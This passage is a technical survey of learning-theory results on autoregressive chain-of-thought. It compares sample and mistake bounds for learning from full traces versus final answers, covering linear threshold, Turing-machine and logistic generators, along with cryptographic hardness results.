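| 3 | 10, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 7 | 1, 10 | 10 |

Every trace contains the code, so one training example reveals A and hence the whole generator. A learner can then predict every complete trace and final answer without error. If the learner sees only final answers and all prompts consist of a single number, each answer reveals only whether that number belongs to A. The task is then to learn an arbitrary finite set of natural numbers, and the class of such sets is not PAC learnable.

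The base class is not learnable either, because its first output on prompts of length 2 again shows only whether one number belongs to A. Full-trace learning is still possible because the second token supplies the missing information. With a finite alphabet, full-trace learning cannot be possible if learning a single step is impossible.

This is consistent with the optimal bound that Li proved for arbitrary alphabets, which is in terms of the DS dimension of the base class. That dimension is infinite in this example, so the bound doesn't apply. Li shows that the dependence on the DS dimension is the best possible in the worst case by letting generation stop after one token, when full-trace learning is the same as learning the base class. For T = 2, a particular class can be far easier to learn.

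Traces of unlimited length have a similar effect, even with binary tokens, as another constructed example shows. Let A_c be the finite set with code c, and represent the number k by the prompt 0ᵏ1. Each generator stores a number c. Given 0ᵏ1 followed by j ones, it outputs 1 if j < c and 0 otherwise. Given 0ᵏ1 followed by j ones and a 0, every generator outputs 1 if k belongs to A_j and 0 otherwise. On all other strings, every generator outputs 0. Generation stops one token after the first generated 0.

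For the prompt 0ᵏ1, the trace is therefore c ones, a 0, and a last token that shows whether k belongs to A_c. If A_c = {1, 3}, the trace for 0001 is ten ones, then 0, then 1. Generators differ only in whether j < c, so the base class behaves like thresholds and has VC dimension 1. By Li's theorem, which allows such stopping rules, the class is learnable from traces at the optimal rate. From final answers alone, the learner again must learn an arbitrary finite set, which is impossible.

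With a fixed T, a base class of VC dimension 1 always has a learnable final-answer class, because d_T is at most of order T. This bound no longer applies when trace length is unlimited. The final answer may depend on a long intermediate result that only a learner with access to the trace can observe.

### Is there a dimension for all generation lengths?

Hanneke and colleagues say their even/odd class only partly justifies restricting the theory to base classes of finite VC dimension, because some other dimension might still capture when final answers are learnable for all T, with or without traces. They leave open whether such a dimension exists.

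The later bounds for learning from traces do not answer this. Li's bound uses the DS dimension of the base class, and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* compares known bounds that use the VC, dual VC, graph, Littlestone and DS dimensions. The graph dimension, like the DS dimension, generalises the VC dimension to more than two labels. With binary tokens, all of these dimensions are infinite whenever the VC dimension is.

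For any fixed T, the counting argument shows that d_T is finite exactly when final answers are learnable, with or without traces. As one expects of a dimension, we can prove that d_T is at least n by exhibiting n prompts and 2^n generators and checking each generator on the strings it passes through. But this gives a separate number for every T. A property of the base class that showed what happens at all generation lengths would be more informative.

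Final answers are learnable at every T, including T = 1, exactly when F has finite VC dimension. Learning at T = 1 is learning F itself, and finite VC dimension guarantees that d_T is finite for every larger T. The question of learnability "for all T" is therefore interesting only if it means all T ≥ 2 and we allow the single-step problem to be unlearnable. Two further derivations, based on the class with an arbitrary function r, show that a single number is of little use in that case.

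No dimension with values in 0, 1, 2, … or infinity can determine, for every T, whether final answers are learnable. Each value would correspond to one set of learnable generation lengths, so only countably many such sets could occur. But by choosing r(T) to be 0 for some T and infinity for all others, we can make any subset of {2, 3, 4, …} the set of learnable lengths, and there are uncountably many subsets. Allowing arbitrary real values would avoid this objection, because the digits of a real number can encode which lengths are learnable, but such a dimension would merely record the answer.

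We could instead ask only for a dimension that is finite exactly when final answers are learnable at every T ≥ 2. To exclude a dimension that merely restates this condition, we also require a bound B(k, T) on d_T for every class of dimension k. No such dimension exists, by a simpler form of the diagonal argument for sublinear growth. Let r(T) be a whole number larger than all of B(0, T), B(1, T), …, B(T, T), and take the corresponding class, which has d_T = r(T) for every T ≥ 2. Since r(T) is always finite, this class must have some finite dimension k. But then d_T exceeds B(k, T) at any T ≥ max(2, k), which is a contradiction. The same argument works if B bounds the number of traces needed at a fixed error and confidence, since traces don't help in this class.

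These derivations rule out two natural versions of what Hanneke and colleagues ask for. They don't rule out a dimension that works for a restricted family of base classes, and Hanneke and colleagues expect that some restriction will have to replace finite VC dimension. In the problematic examples, the length of the current string determines whether the generator repeats a stored bit or hides it. A useful theorem might bound d_T for all T ≥ 2 under a condition that prevents this switching but still allows the first token to be unlearnable.

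Even for a single T, d_T determines the number of traces needed only up to a factor that can be as large as T, or larger when very few traces suffice. Two base classes with the same d_T can therefore differ widely in how much their traces help. A dimension for trace-supervised learning would have to account for the information in the intermediate tokens as well as the number of labellings the final answers produce.

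## Linear thresholds and Turing machines: sample counts and computing time

*Linear threshold generators* are a more natural base class than bit sequences or lists with arbitrary labels. Such a generator multiplies each of the last d bits of the string by a fixed weight, adds the products and an offset, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If the string has fewer than d bits, the missing bits count as 0. For example, if d = 2, both weights are −1 and the offset is 1, the generator outputs 0 only after two 1s in a row, so the prompt 10 produces the trace 110110….

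### Final answers need d² examples, traces need d

The VC dimension of this class is d + 1, so the general bound for final answers is of order dT. Joshi and colleagues found a second bound that does not grow with T. Although the weights are real numbers, the class contains only finitely many different generators, because the output depends only on the last d bits, which can take 2^d values. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, linear thresholds can label these 2^d strings in at most (e·2^d/(d + 1))^(d+1) ways. The logarithm of this number is of order d². Since d_T is never more than log₂|F|, it is at most of order d² for every T. Together, the two bounds limit d_T to the smaller of dT and d², up to a constant factor.

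For d = 10, the final-answer class shatters at most 87 prompts. By the bound for finite classes, 1,310 final answers are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, even if T is a million.

Joshi and colleagues bounded the number of traces needed at order d ln T or d², whichever is smaller. Hanneke and colleagues improved this to order d by using the separator with the widest possible margin. This separator gives a stable compression scheme that keeps at most d + 1 one-step examples, so on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε traces suffice for every T. Li's later theorem gives the same rate, but the maximum-margin learner has the advantage of returning a linear threshold generator.

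This left a gap for large T, with a bound of order d for traces and one of order d² for final answers. Joshi and colleagues did not know whether the gap was real or whether a better proof would close it. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that it is real. For every T ≥ d², they showed that

d_T ≥ d²/3024².

They fix the offset at −1, but a lower bound for this smaller class also holds when the offset is free. They credit an OpenAI model, GPT Astra, with finding the main proof technique.

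To shatter on the order of d² prompts with only d weights, a generator has to pack many labels into each weight. The proof arranges the labels in a square table with m rows and m columns, where m is proportional to d. It reads each row as a binary number and puts these m numbers into m of the weights. Each prompt stands for one row and one column, and the generator must compute the corresponding digit. For a row that contains the number 21, or 10101 in binary, it recovers the digits from the largest to the smallest:

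| Round | Test | Digit | Value recovered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 − 0 ≥ 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 21 − 16 ≥ 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 21 − 16 ≥ 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 − 20 ≥ 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 21 − 20 ≥ 1 | 1 | 21 |

Each test is a linear threshold. The string contains m bits that mark the row. Only one of them is 1, so together they add that row's number to the weighted sum. Other bits record the digits found so far and point to the next digit. Their weights are −1, −2, −4 and so on, so they subtract the value of the digits already found and the place value of the next one.

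The harder part is using a single threshold for every step, since recording a digit requires different weights from testing one. In a linear threshold generator, each weight applies at a fixed distance, so the fifth weight always multiplies the bit five places back. The generator writes its current state as a block of 378(m + 2) bits and then writes the next block one bit at a time. Doron-Arad and colleagues choose the positions within a block so that the weights for one kind of update do not interfere with the others. There are about m rounds and each takes a number of bits proportional to m, which is why the theorem requires T ≥ d².

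The prompts must not depend on the labels. The first two blocks depend only on the row, so each prompt is a stretch of d bits taken from those blocks and the zeros before them. The column determines where the stretch is cut, so that step T produces the bit that records the desired digit. The recorded digits stay the same after the last round, so the construction also works for larger T.

When T is at least d², learning at fixed accuracy and confidence therefore requires on the order of d² final answers but only on the order of d traces. The constants are far from practical, since the bound divides d² by more than nine million, and even the construction behind it shatters more than d prompts only once d reaches about 144,000. For smaller T, the order of d_T is still uncertain. A smaller table of labels gives a lower bound of order T, so at T = d the dimension could be anywhere between order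 d and order d².

### Computing time

These results concern how many examples a learner needs, and a finite VC dimension places no limit on computing time. For d = 10, a learner that tried generators one at a time until it found a consistent one might have to try an enormous number of them.

With traces, a much faster method exists. In the example with d = 2, let w₁ be the weight of the last bit, w₂ the weight of the bit before it, and b the offset. The prompt 10 with the trace 110 tells the learner that

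w₂ + b ≥ 0, w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

The weights −1 and −1 with offset 1 satisfy all three conditions. In general, m traces give mT inequalities in d + 1 unknowns, and finding a solution is a linear programming problem, solvable in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues point out that the same reduction works for any base class that has moderate VC dimension and an efficient algorithm for finding a rule that fits given one-step examples.

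If the learner knows only that the third token is 0, the first two tokens could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each possibility gives a different system of inequalities. A trace of T tokens has 2^(T−1) possibilities per prompt, and the learner would have to pick one for every prompt so that all the inequalities have a common solution.

This shows only that the obvious method is slow. To rule out every polynomial-time method, Joshi and colleagues assume that *threshold circuits* are hard to learn. A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a linear threshold of the inputs and of earlier gates. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is its number of layers. They assume that for circuits of some constant depth and some polynomial limit on size, no polynomial-time learner achieves even a fixed error below 1/2. This assumption would follow from the hardness of several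 well-studied problems, such as inverting RSA encryption.

Suppose circuit inputs can be translated into prompts so that, for every circuit of a given size and depth, some linear threshold generator produces the circuit's output as its final answer. The translation must be the same for all circuits, since the learner doesn't know which circuit produced the labels. An efficient final-answer learner could then be used to learn circuits efficiently, by translating each training input into a prompt, keeping its label, and running the learner. By assumption, circuits can't be learned efficiently, so no efficient final-answer learner exists.

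### Simulating a circuit with one threshold

For a circuit with n inputs, s gates and depth L, Joshi and colleagues' simulation takes up to (s + 2)^L(n + 1) steps and about twice as many weights. Both counts are polynomial when L is constant but exponential when L grows with the circuit's size. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) removes the dependence on depth with a simulation that takes on the order of s² steps and ns + s² weights.

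In their construction, each gate writes its value at a scheduled step. If gate i writes at step tᵢ and gate j at a later step tⱼ, the value of gate i is tⱼ − tᵢ places back when gate j is computed, so the connection between them must use the weight at that distance. If four gates wrote at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, the connections from gate 1 to gate 2 and from gate 2 to gate 3 would both use the weight at distance 1, even if the circuit gives them different weights. With steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, the six pairs of gates have six different distances, from 1 to 6, so each connection has its own weight.

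A *Sidon set* is a set of numbers whose pairwise distances all differ. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán showed in 1941 how to construct one with s members, none much larger than 4s². Magen and colleagues use such a set to schedule both the gates and the positions of the inputs in the prompt.

The generator must output 0 at the steps in between. The prompt contains a 1 far from its end, and this 1 lines up with a different weight at each step as the string grows. That weight is the gate's offset at steps that output a gate's value, and a large negative number at all other steps.

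For ten inputs and ten gates, the older bound is 19,008 steps at depth 3 and about 2.7 million at depth 5. The new construction needs fewer than 1,600 steps at any depth. Magen and colleagues also show that the number of steps must grow at least quadratically in any scheme that gives each connection its own weight in this way. In a chain of L gates whose connections all have different weights, the L − 1 gaps between successive gates must all differ, so they add up to at least 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1).

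This improvement matters for hardness because polynomial-time computations correspond to polynomial-size circuits that may be very deep. With the new simulation, a linear threshold generator can carry out any such computation with polynomially many weights and steps. Final-answer learning is then intractable if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. From a one-way function, cryptographers can build functions with small circuits whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. A learner that predicted those outputs would distinguish them from coin flips. The assumption that one-way functions exist is weaker than those Joshi and colleagues used, and most of cryptography depends on it.

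Both assumptions concern polynomial time, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, would not by itself contradict either. A running time such as 2^√n still grows faster than any polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would refute both assumptions, because a learner could use it to find a small circuit that fits the training data.

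The simulation by Magen and colleagues also works for *ReLU* units, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They also tested learning from traces on a neural network that classifies small colour images. They recorded the values of all the network's units on 4,000 images, arranged them as traces, and trained a single repeated ReLU unit on them, with plain weighted sums for the ten output scores. On new images, the trained unit agreed with the network 99.5 percent of the time, and both classified about 72 percent of the images correctly. The experiment shows how much traces can reveal when they include every intermediate value. It does not offer a way to make networks smaller, because the single unit has to store all the network's weights.

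### Turing machines and program length

When a linear threshold generator simulates a program, the number of traces a learner needs grows with the running time. For a program that takes τ steps on n input bits, the construction of Magen and colleagues uses on the order of nτ + τ² weights, up to logarithmic factors. In principle, about S examples should be enough to learn a program of S bits, however long it runs, because there are only 2^S such programs. Linear thresholds cannot achieve this because each new token depends only on the last d bits, so d must be at least as large as the memory the program uses.

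Joshi and colleagues therefore designed a base class around *Turing machines*, a standard model of computation. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and S internal states. Its transition table has one entry for each combination of a state and a symbol under the head, which can be 0, 1 or blank. Each entry gives the next state, the symbol to write, and whether the head moves one cell left, moves one cell right, or stays in place.

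Each token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the move. The prompt uses the same format, as though the machine had just written the input on the tape. To produce the next token, the generator does the following:

1. Take the current state from the last token.
2. Add up all the moves so far to find the position of the head.
3. Find the most recent token that wrote at this position and read its symbol. If there is none, the cell is blank.
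4. Look up the state and the symbol in the transition table and output the entry.

The table has 3S entries with 6S possible values each, so there are (6S)^(3S) generators. The bound for finite classes then gives a sample size of order (S ln S + ln(1/δ))/ε. For ten states and the usual tolerances, 2,549 examples are enough, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a billion.

The same number of examples is enough when the learner sees only final answers, but it would have to find a suitable table among more than 10^53 candidates. With traces the task is easy, because only the last of the four steps depends on the machine. The learner carries out the first three steps at every point of each training trace and copies the next token into the corresponding entry of its table. It can fill in the remaining entries arbitrarily. The computing time is polynomial in the length of the traces,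 so longer computations take more time to process but don't require more examples.

Step 3 resembles *attention*, which transformers, the usual architecture of language models, use to retrieve information from earlier in the text. In attention, the current position has a query, each earlier position has a key and a value, and the result comes from the values whose keys best match the query. In step 3, the query is the head's position on the tape, the keys are the tape positions where earlier tokens wrote, and the values are the symbols they wrote.

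Joshi and colleagues give the j-th token the score −2(query − key)² − 1/j, except that the first token always has the score −1. Suppose the input is 10 and the machine has taken two steps, after which the head is at position 2:

| Token | Symbol | Written at position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |

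Tokens 3 and 5 both wrote at position 2, and the term 1/j favours the later one, so the generator correctly reads a 1. If no token had written at the head's position, attention would select the first token and the generator would read a blank. Step 2 can also use attention, by averaging all the moves and multiplying by their number.

Earlier work started from transformers and showed that they can simulate Turing machines. Joshi and colleagues instead started from the requirement that learning depend on program length, and arrived at an operation much like attention. They use an idealised version that selects exactly the best match, whereas practical transformers blend many values and compute with limited precision.

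### Traces from several generators

The efficient methods above rely on all the traces coming from the same generator. But people who solve the same problem may write down different steps, and collections of worked solutions often combine several sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* examines the case in which several generators from the base class give the same final answers but different traces. On the order of d²/ε examples are still enough, since a learner could ignore the traces and use only the final answers, but the learner may no longer be able to compute a good predictor in polynomial time.

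In the first result, two linear threshold generators handle different prompts. Each training trace is labeled with the generator that produced it, but new prompts have no label showing which generator would handle them. If either of two cryptographic assumptions holds, no polynomial-time learner can predict the final answers in general.

The proof uses generators whose traces add no information to the final answers. In a simplified example, the prompts are the numbers from 1 to 10, and the answer is 1 for 3, 4, 7 and 8 and 0 for the rest. One generator checks whether the number lies in 3–4 and then whether it lies in 7–8, and answers 1 if either check succeeds. The other checks that the number lies outside 1–2, outside 5–6 and outside 9–10, and answers 1 if all three checks succeed. If the first generator handled the number 4, its checks would give 10, which would reveal that the number lies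 in 3–4. So the second generator handles all prompts with the answer 1, where its checks always give 111, and the first handles all prompts with the answer 0, where its checks always give 00. A learner could write these traces itself from the final answers. The actual proof uses the decryption function of a cryptosystem, which has a similar interval structure.

A learner can still fit a separate predictor to each generator's traces. For a new prompt, it then has two candidate traces, one of which is very likely correct, but it has no efficient way to tell which. If it could efficiently learn which generator handles which prompts, it could choose between the two traces.

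In the second result, a randomly chosen generator handles each prompt, and the learner does not know which one. If it did, it could use only the traces from a single generator. Without this information, the task is again intractable under the same assumptions. The proof uses several versions of the first generator above, which make the same checks in different orders. When the answer is 1, exactly one check succeeds, and the random choice of generator puts this success at a random place in the trace. When the answer is 0, all checks fail. The learner could again have produced such traces from the answers alone. This proof requires the number of generators to grow slowly with d, though the paper conjectures that two are enough.

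One of the two assumptions is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers with subexponential time. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not directly refute this either, because the 3-SAT formula is larger than the lattice problem it encodes. A running time subexponential in the formula's size can still be exponential in the size of the original problem.

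The third result is positive and applies to any base class for which fitting the traces of a single generator is easy, as long as d_T grows at most polynomially. The learner starts with a set of prompts and final answers and can request traces for batches of prompts it chooses. All traces in a batch come from one generator, but an adversary may choose a different generator for each batch. The learner uses *boosting*, a method that combines many mediocre predictors into a good one. It fits a generator to the first batch, gives more weight to the prompts this generator answers incorrectly, draws the next batch according to the new weights, and repeats. The final predictor is a weighted majority vote of the fitted generators.

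Each batch needs on the order of d_T traces, whatever the target error, and the number of batches grows only roughly as log(1/ε). The total number of final answers still grows like 1/ε. It remains open whether a learner that must choose all its batches in advance can do as well.

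## Adversarially chosen prompts and random tokens

So far, prompts have been independent draws from one distribution, and a generator has always produced the same trace from the same prompt. But later prompts in a conversation may depend on earlier answers, and language models usually draw each token at random. Each of these changes affects how much a learner gains from seeing traces.

### Mistake bounds with and without traces

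In the online version, an adversary picks a prompt each round and the learner predicts the final answer. The adversary then reveals either the correct final answer or the complete trace. As in Littlestone's game, some generator in F must fit everything revealed. Let L be the Littlestone dimension of F, the number of mistakes an optimal learner makes when T = 1.

Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that some learner that sees traces makes at most L mistakes, whatever T is. Their learner adapts the Standard Optimal Algorithm to whole traces, keeping the set V of generators that fit all the traces so far. A new prompt splits V into parts, one for each possible trace, and the learner predicts the trace whose part has the largest Littlestone dimension.

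Suppose V has dimension k. At most one of the parts can also have dimension k. If two parts did, their traces would first differ at some token. The traces agree before that token, so the generators in both parts are applied to the same string, on which one part outputs 0 and the other 1. Putting this string at the root, with a mistake tree of depth k below each branch, would give V a tree of depth k + 1, contradicting its dimension of k. The dimension of V therefore falls by at least one whenever the learner predicts a wrong trace, which it does whenever its final answer is wrong. The argument works for any set of tokens, even an infinite one. No smaller bound holds for every class, because a generator may repeat its first token.

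If the adversary reveals only final answers, the tree argument from the PAC setting still applies. The second prompt may now depend on the first answer, but a tree can have different prompts on different branches. The adversary can therefore force at most on the order of L ln(LT) mistakes.

In the earlier example with T = 16 and eight variants of one baseline generator, an adversary that reveals only final answers can force three mistakes with the three shattered prompts. If it reveals traces, the position of the first 1 in the first trace identifies the variant, so the learner makes at most one mistake.

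The full class behind this example has L = 1. For every monotone-subadditive rate r that is at most ¼ log₂ T for large T, a class of this type has an optimal mistake bound of order r(T). The shattered prompts give the lower bound. A learner that predicts with the baseline until its first mistake can match it up to a constant factor. The prompt in that round begins with s zeros followed by a 1, and knowing s leaves only 2^r(s) possible variants. If s is at most 10T, the learner then predicts with the majority of the remaining variants. Each further mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most r(s) more mistakes, and r(s) ≤ 10r(T) because r is subadditive. If s is larger, T steps are too few to reach the binary digits that encode the variant. The final answer is then 1 for only one prompt of this form, so the learner predicts 0 for all of them until a second mistake reveals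 the variant.

Rates up to order L ln T also occur. The random class from the PAC setting has d_T of this order, and an adversary can force one mistake on each prompt in a shattered set. For classes of finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically in T without traces and does not increase with T when traces are available.

A finite VC dimension is not enough for either guarantee. In the bit-sequence class, 90 traces of any length were enough for random prompts at the usual tolerances. But an adversary can force a mistake in every round, even though it reveals every trace. It uses the part of the sequence that the learner already knows as the next prompt. The final answer is T bits further on, so nothing the learner has seen determines it, and the adversary can declare any prediction wrong. The trace then extends the known part by T bits, and the adversary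 uses this longer string as the next prompt.

The online results also matter for random data. Doron-Arad and colleagues recall that a hypothesis class is privately PAC learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Private learning means that the learner's output must reveal little about any single training example.

If no generator in F fits everything revealed, one usually measures *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best generator in F. Learning from final answers can achieve regret of order √(R·L·ln T) over R rounds. The trace-predicting learner has no comparable guarantee, because it counts every wrong trace as a mistake, even if the final answer is right. Altabaa and colleagues found the same obstacle for random prompts. It is an open question whether another online learner can overcome it.

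### Traces and linear thresholds

For linear threshold generators with d weights, traces reduce the number of examples needed from order d² to order d when prompts are random and T is at least d². When an adversary chooses the prompts, the optimal number of mistakes is of order d² for every T, with or without traces.

The upper bound holds because there are only 2^(O(d²)) such generators, so a learner that follows the majority vote of those not yet ruled out makes at most O(d²) mistakes.

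For the lower bound, Doron-Arad and colleagues use a "latch", a generator that computes one linear threshold and then repeats the result. Take the rule that outputs 1 on two bits z₁z₂ if z₁ − z₂ − ½ ≥ 0, so only on 10. We append 10 to the two bits to get a prompt, and give the last four bits of the string, from oldest to newest, the weights 1, −1, 1.5 and 8, with offset −2:

| Prompt | First score | Trace |
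|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 | 1111… |
| 0110 | −1 + 1.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 0000… |

On the prompt, the third weight and the offset add up to −½, the offset of the original rule. If the first output is 1, the large weight on the newest bit keeps the score positive from then on. If it is 0, the string ends in 00, so neither of the last two weights contributes, and the score stays negative. The same construction turns any threshold on d − 2 bits into a linear threshold generator with d weights.

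Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao proved in 2014 that linear thresholds on strings of n bits have Littlestone dimension of order n². An adversary can therefore use the single-step strategy with 10 appended to every input. The trace consists of copies of the final answer, so it gives the learner no further information. As with thresholds on a line, an adversary can exploit small differences between rules that inputs drawn from a fixed distribution would rarely reveal.

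The latch also shows that at least on the order of d traces are necessary for random prompts, for every T ≥ 2. At fixed accuracy and confidence, the requirements are as follows:

| Setting | Final answers only | Complete traces |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, random prompts, T ≥ d² | order d² | order d |
| Mistakes, adversarial prompts, T ≥ 2 | order d² | order d² |

Traces still help with computing time. Wolfgang Maass and György Turán found a polynomial-time learner for single thresholds that makes at most on the order of d² ln d mistakes. To predict a trace, this learner predicts one token at a time and appends each prediction to the string. When the true trace arrives, we train the learner on its T one-step examples. If the predicted final answer was wrong, the learner must have predicted the first wrong token from a correct string. Each wrong final answer therefore includes at least one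 mistake by the one-step learner, so the bound on wrong final answers does not grow with T. Without traces, if threshold circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time learner can keep the number of mistakes polynomial, because we could convert such a learner into an efficient PAC learner for final answers.

### Generators that give probabilities

Randomness can make final answers nearly uninformative even when the class contains only two generators. Suppose one generator copies the last bit of the string with probability 3/4 and flips it otherwise, while the other flips it with probability 3/4 and copies it otherwise. With T = 9 and the empty prompt, whose last bit we count as 0, the final token is 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/1024 under the first generator and 1/2 + 1/1024 under the second. A single trace shows nine copies or flips, and whichever is more common identifies the generator with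 probability about 95 percent. Reaching the same confidence without traces takes about 700,000 final answers.

Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that for odd T, any learner that sees only final answers can have expected regret of order 2^T over about 4^T rounds, whereas the regret for predicting single tokens is bounded. Regret is the number of mistakes beyond those of a predictor that knows the true generator. The average regret per round is only about 2^(−T), because both final-token probabilities are so close to 1/2 that a learner reporting 1/2 would be almost exactly right.

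The PAC model in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* therefore asks for probabilities. A generator assigns every string x a probability p(x) that the next token is 1. For T = 2, the probability that the final token is 1 is

q(x) = p(x)·p(x1) + (1 − p(x))·p(x0),

where x1 and x0 are the string with a 1 or a 0 appended. The learner has to predict q(x) for a new prompt. If its prediction is q̂(x), the error on that prompt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

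q ln(q/q̂) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q̂)),

averaged over prompts. This equals the expected increase in *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the token that occurred. If the true probability is 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 has error 0.026 and a prediction of 0.5 has error 0.19. A prediction of 1 has infinite error because it rules out a token that can occur.

When the generator is random, each token of a trace is one sample from the next-token distribution that the learner is trying to estimate, whereas a deterministic generator's token is the correct label for the string before it. A second trace from the same prompt may diverge at the first token and pass through different strings, so the learner may see only one sample for most of the strings it encounters.

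### From one step to T steps

A learner for single tokens can still be used to learn from traces, provided that its error is T times smaller. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that if m one-step examples are enough for error ε/T, then m traces are enough for error ε in the final-token probability, with the same confidence:

1. For each trace, pick a step U from 1 to T at random. Use the string before the U-th token as the input and that token as its label.
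2. Give these m examples to the one-step learner. They are independent, since each comes from a different trace, so the learner returns probabilities p̂ with average error at most ε/T on such strings.
3. Use p̂ for all T steps, and compute the resulting probability that the final token is 1.

The proof uses the *chain rule* for KL divergence. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio of its true to predicted probability is a sum of T terms, one for each token. Averaging over traces from the true generator turns each term into the average error at that step. The KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of whole traces is the sum of these errors, or T times the average one-step error, which is at most T · ε/T = ε. Ignoring all tokens but the last cannot increase a KL divergence, so the error on the final token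 is also at most ε.

Malach's bound for rules that change at every step divides the error by T in the same way. Later proofs avoided this division for a fixed deterministic generator, but it is unavoidable for some classes when tokens are random. For example, with T = 100, a generator might output 1 with a small probability p at each step until the first 1 appears, and only 1s after that. The final token is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is about 0.53 for p = 0.0075 and 0.72 for p = 0.0125. Predicting p = 0.01 in both cases gives a one-step error of at most 0.00035. The predicted final-token probability is then 0.63, and its error is about 0.023 in the first case and 0.015 in the second, roughly 50 to 70 times the one-step error.

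### Why equal accuracy allows no comparison

The same example shows why we can't bound the number of traces by the number of one-step examples at the same ε. Suppose there are K prompts, each with its own unknown value of p, either 0.0075 or 0.0125. For ε = 0.01, the one-step learner needs no data, since it can always predict p = 0.01. For the final token, no fixed prediction is good enough for both values, so the learner must learn p for many of the prompts. The number of traces it needs grows with K, and K can be as large as we like.

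Traces and final answers are not comparable at equal accuracy either. In a simplified version of a construction by Doron-Arad and colleagues, a large number of ordinary prompts have final-token probabilities of about 0.43 or 0.57, chosen so that predicting 0.5 has error exactly 0.01. One rare prompt always has the final token b, an unknown bit that also appears early in every trace. One trace is enough for ε = 0.01, because the learner can read b from it, predict b for the rare prompt and predict 0.5 for all others, which keeps the average error below 0.01.

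If the rare prompt is rare enough, a learner that sees only final answers will probably never encounter it. When the learner guesses b poorly, the extra error raises its average error to just above 0.01. To compensate, the learner would have to learn the probabilities of some ordinary prompts more precisely, but if there are enough ordinary prompts, any given number of examples will cover too few of them to make up the difference.

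Both examples depend on an exact accuracy threshold. The second stops working if the learner with traces must reach a somewhat smaller error, since it then has to learn about the ordinary prompts too. This is why the general bound of (40T/ε)(1 + m) final answers assumes that m traces achieve error ε/24. Doron-Arad and colleagues combine the two effects in one finite class, where learning requires more traces than one-step examples, and more final answers than traces, both by arbitrarily large factors. The class depends on the chosen ε, so the theorem does not imply that any natural class behaves this way.

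For a finite class F, 3 ln(|F| + 1)/ε examples, rounded up, are enough to reach error ε with probability at least 2/3, for any T and with either traces or final answers. For 1,000 generators and ε = 0.05, that is 415 examples. The number of examples needed can therefore differ greatly between traces and final answers only when the class is large.

### Logistic generators

A *logistic generator* is the natural random counterpart of a linear threshold generator. It computes the same weighted sum s of the last d bits plus an offset, but outputs 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) instead of only when s ≥ 0. At T = d², learning takes on the order of d/ε traces or d²/ε final answers, up to logarithmic factors, however large the weights are. Doron-Arad and colleagues credit the upper bound for traces to Pahan Dewasurendra and prove a matching lower bound.

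The lower bound for final answers comes from the deterministic case, where linear threshold generators shatter on the order of d² prompts. A logistic generator becomes almost deterministic if we shift the offset slightly so that no score is exactly zero, then multiply all weights and the offset by a large number. For example, if every score is at least ½ in absolute value and d = 100, so that T = 10,000, multiplying by 33 makes the probability that its trace differs from the threshold generator's less than 1 in 1,000. The learner then faces essentially the same unknown labels as in the deterministic case.

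The proof of the upper bound replaces the infinite class with a finite grid of weights. A finite grid works even for very large weights, because there are only 2^d possible inputs and a large score only has to stay large. The logarithm of the grid's size is of order d² ln d + d ln(T/ε), which gives the rate for final answers.

Traces also let the learner run in polynomial time, because the log loss of the observed tokens is a convex function of the weights and can be minimised as in ordinary logistic regression. To predict the final token for a new prompt, the learner runs the learned generator many times and averages the last tokens. This method needs more traces than the optimal rate requires, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time learner can succeed with about d/ε traces.

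Learning from final answers alone is impossible in polynomial time if *learning parity with noise* is hard. In that problem, each example is a random string of n bits, labeled 1 if the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd and 0 otherwise, and each label is flipped with some fixed probability. A logistic generator can produce such labels in n + 1 steps. At step k, for k up to n, it outputs 1 if there are at least k ones in the hidden positions. With n = 5 and three ones in those positions, the first five tokens are almost certainly 11100. Their alternating sum, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0, is 1, so the number of ones is odd, and the last step outputs this parity with the required noise. The count can be read from the full trace, but a learner given only final answers sees just the noisy parity. If such a learner were efficient, it would solve the parity problem, even if it achieved only some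 fixed small error.

### When the true generator lies outside the class

The guarantees for random tokens so far assume that F contains the true generator. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop this assumption for learning the distribution of whole traces. They measure error by the *squared Hellinger distance* between the true distribution P and the predicted distribution Q, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this distance is the sum of (√P(z) − √Q(z))² over all traces z, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The learner's error should be at most C times the smallest error of any generator in F, plus a term that vanishes as the number of traces grows.

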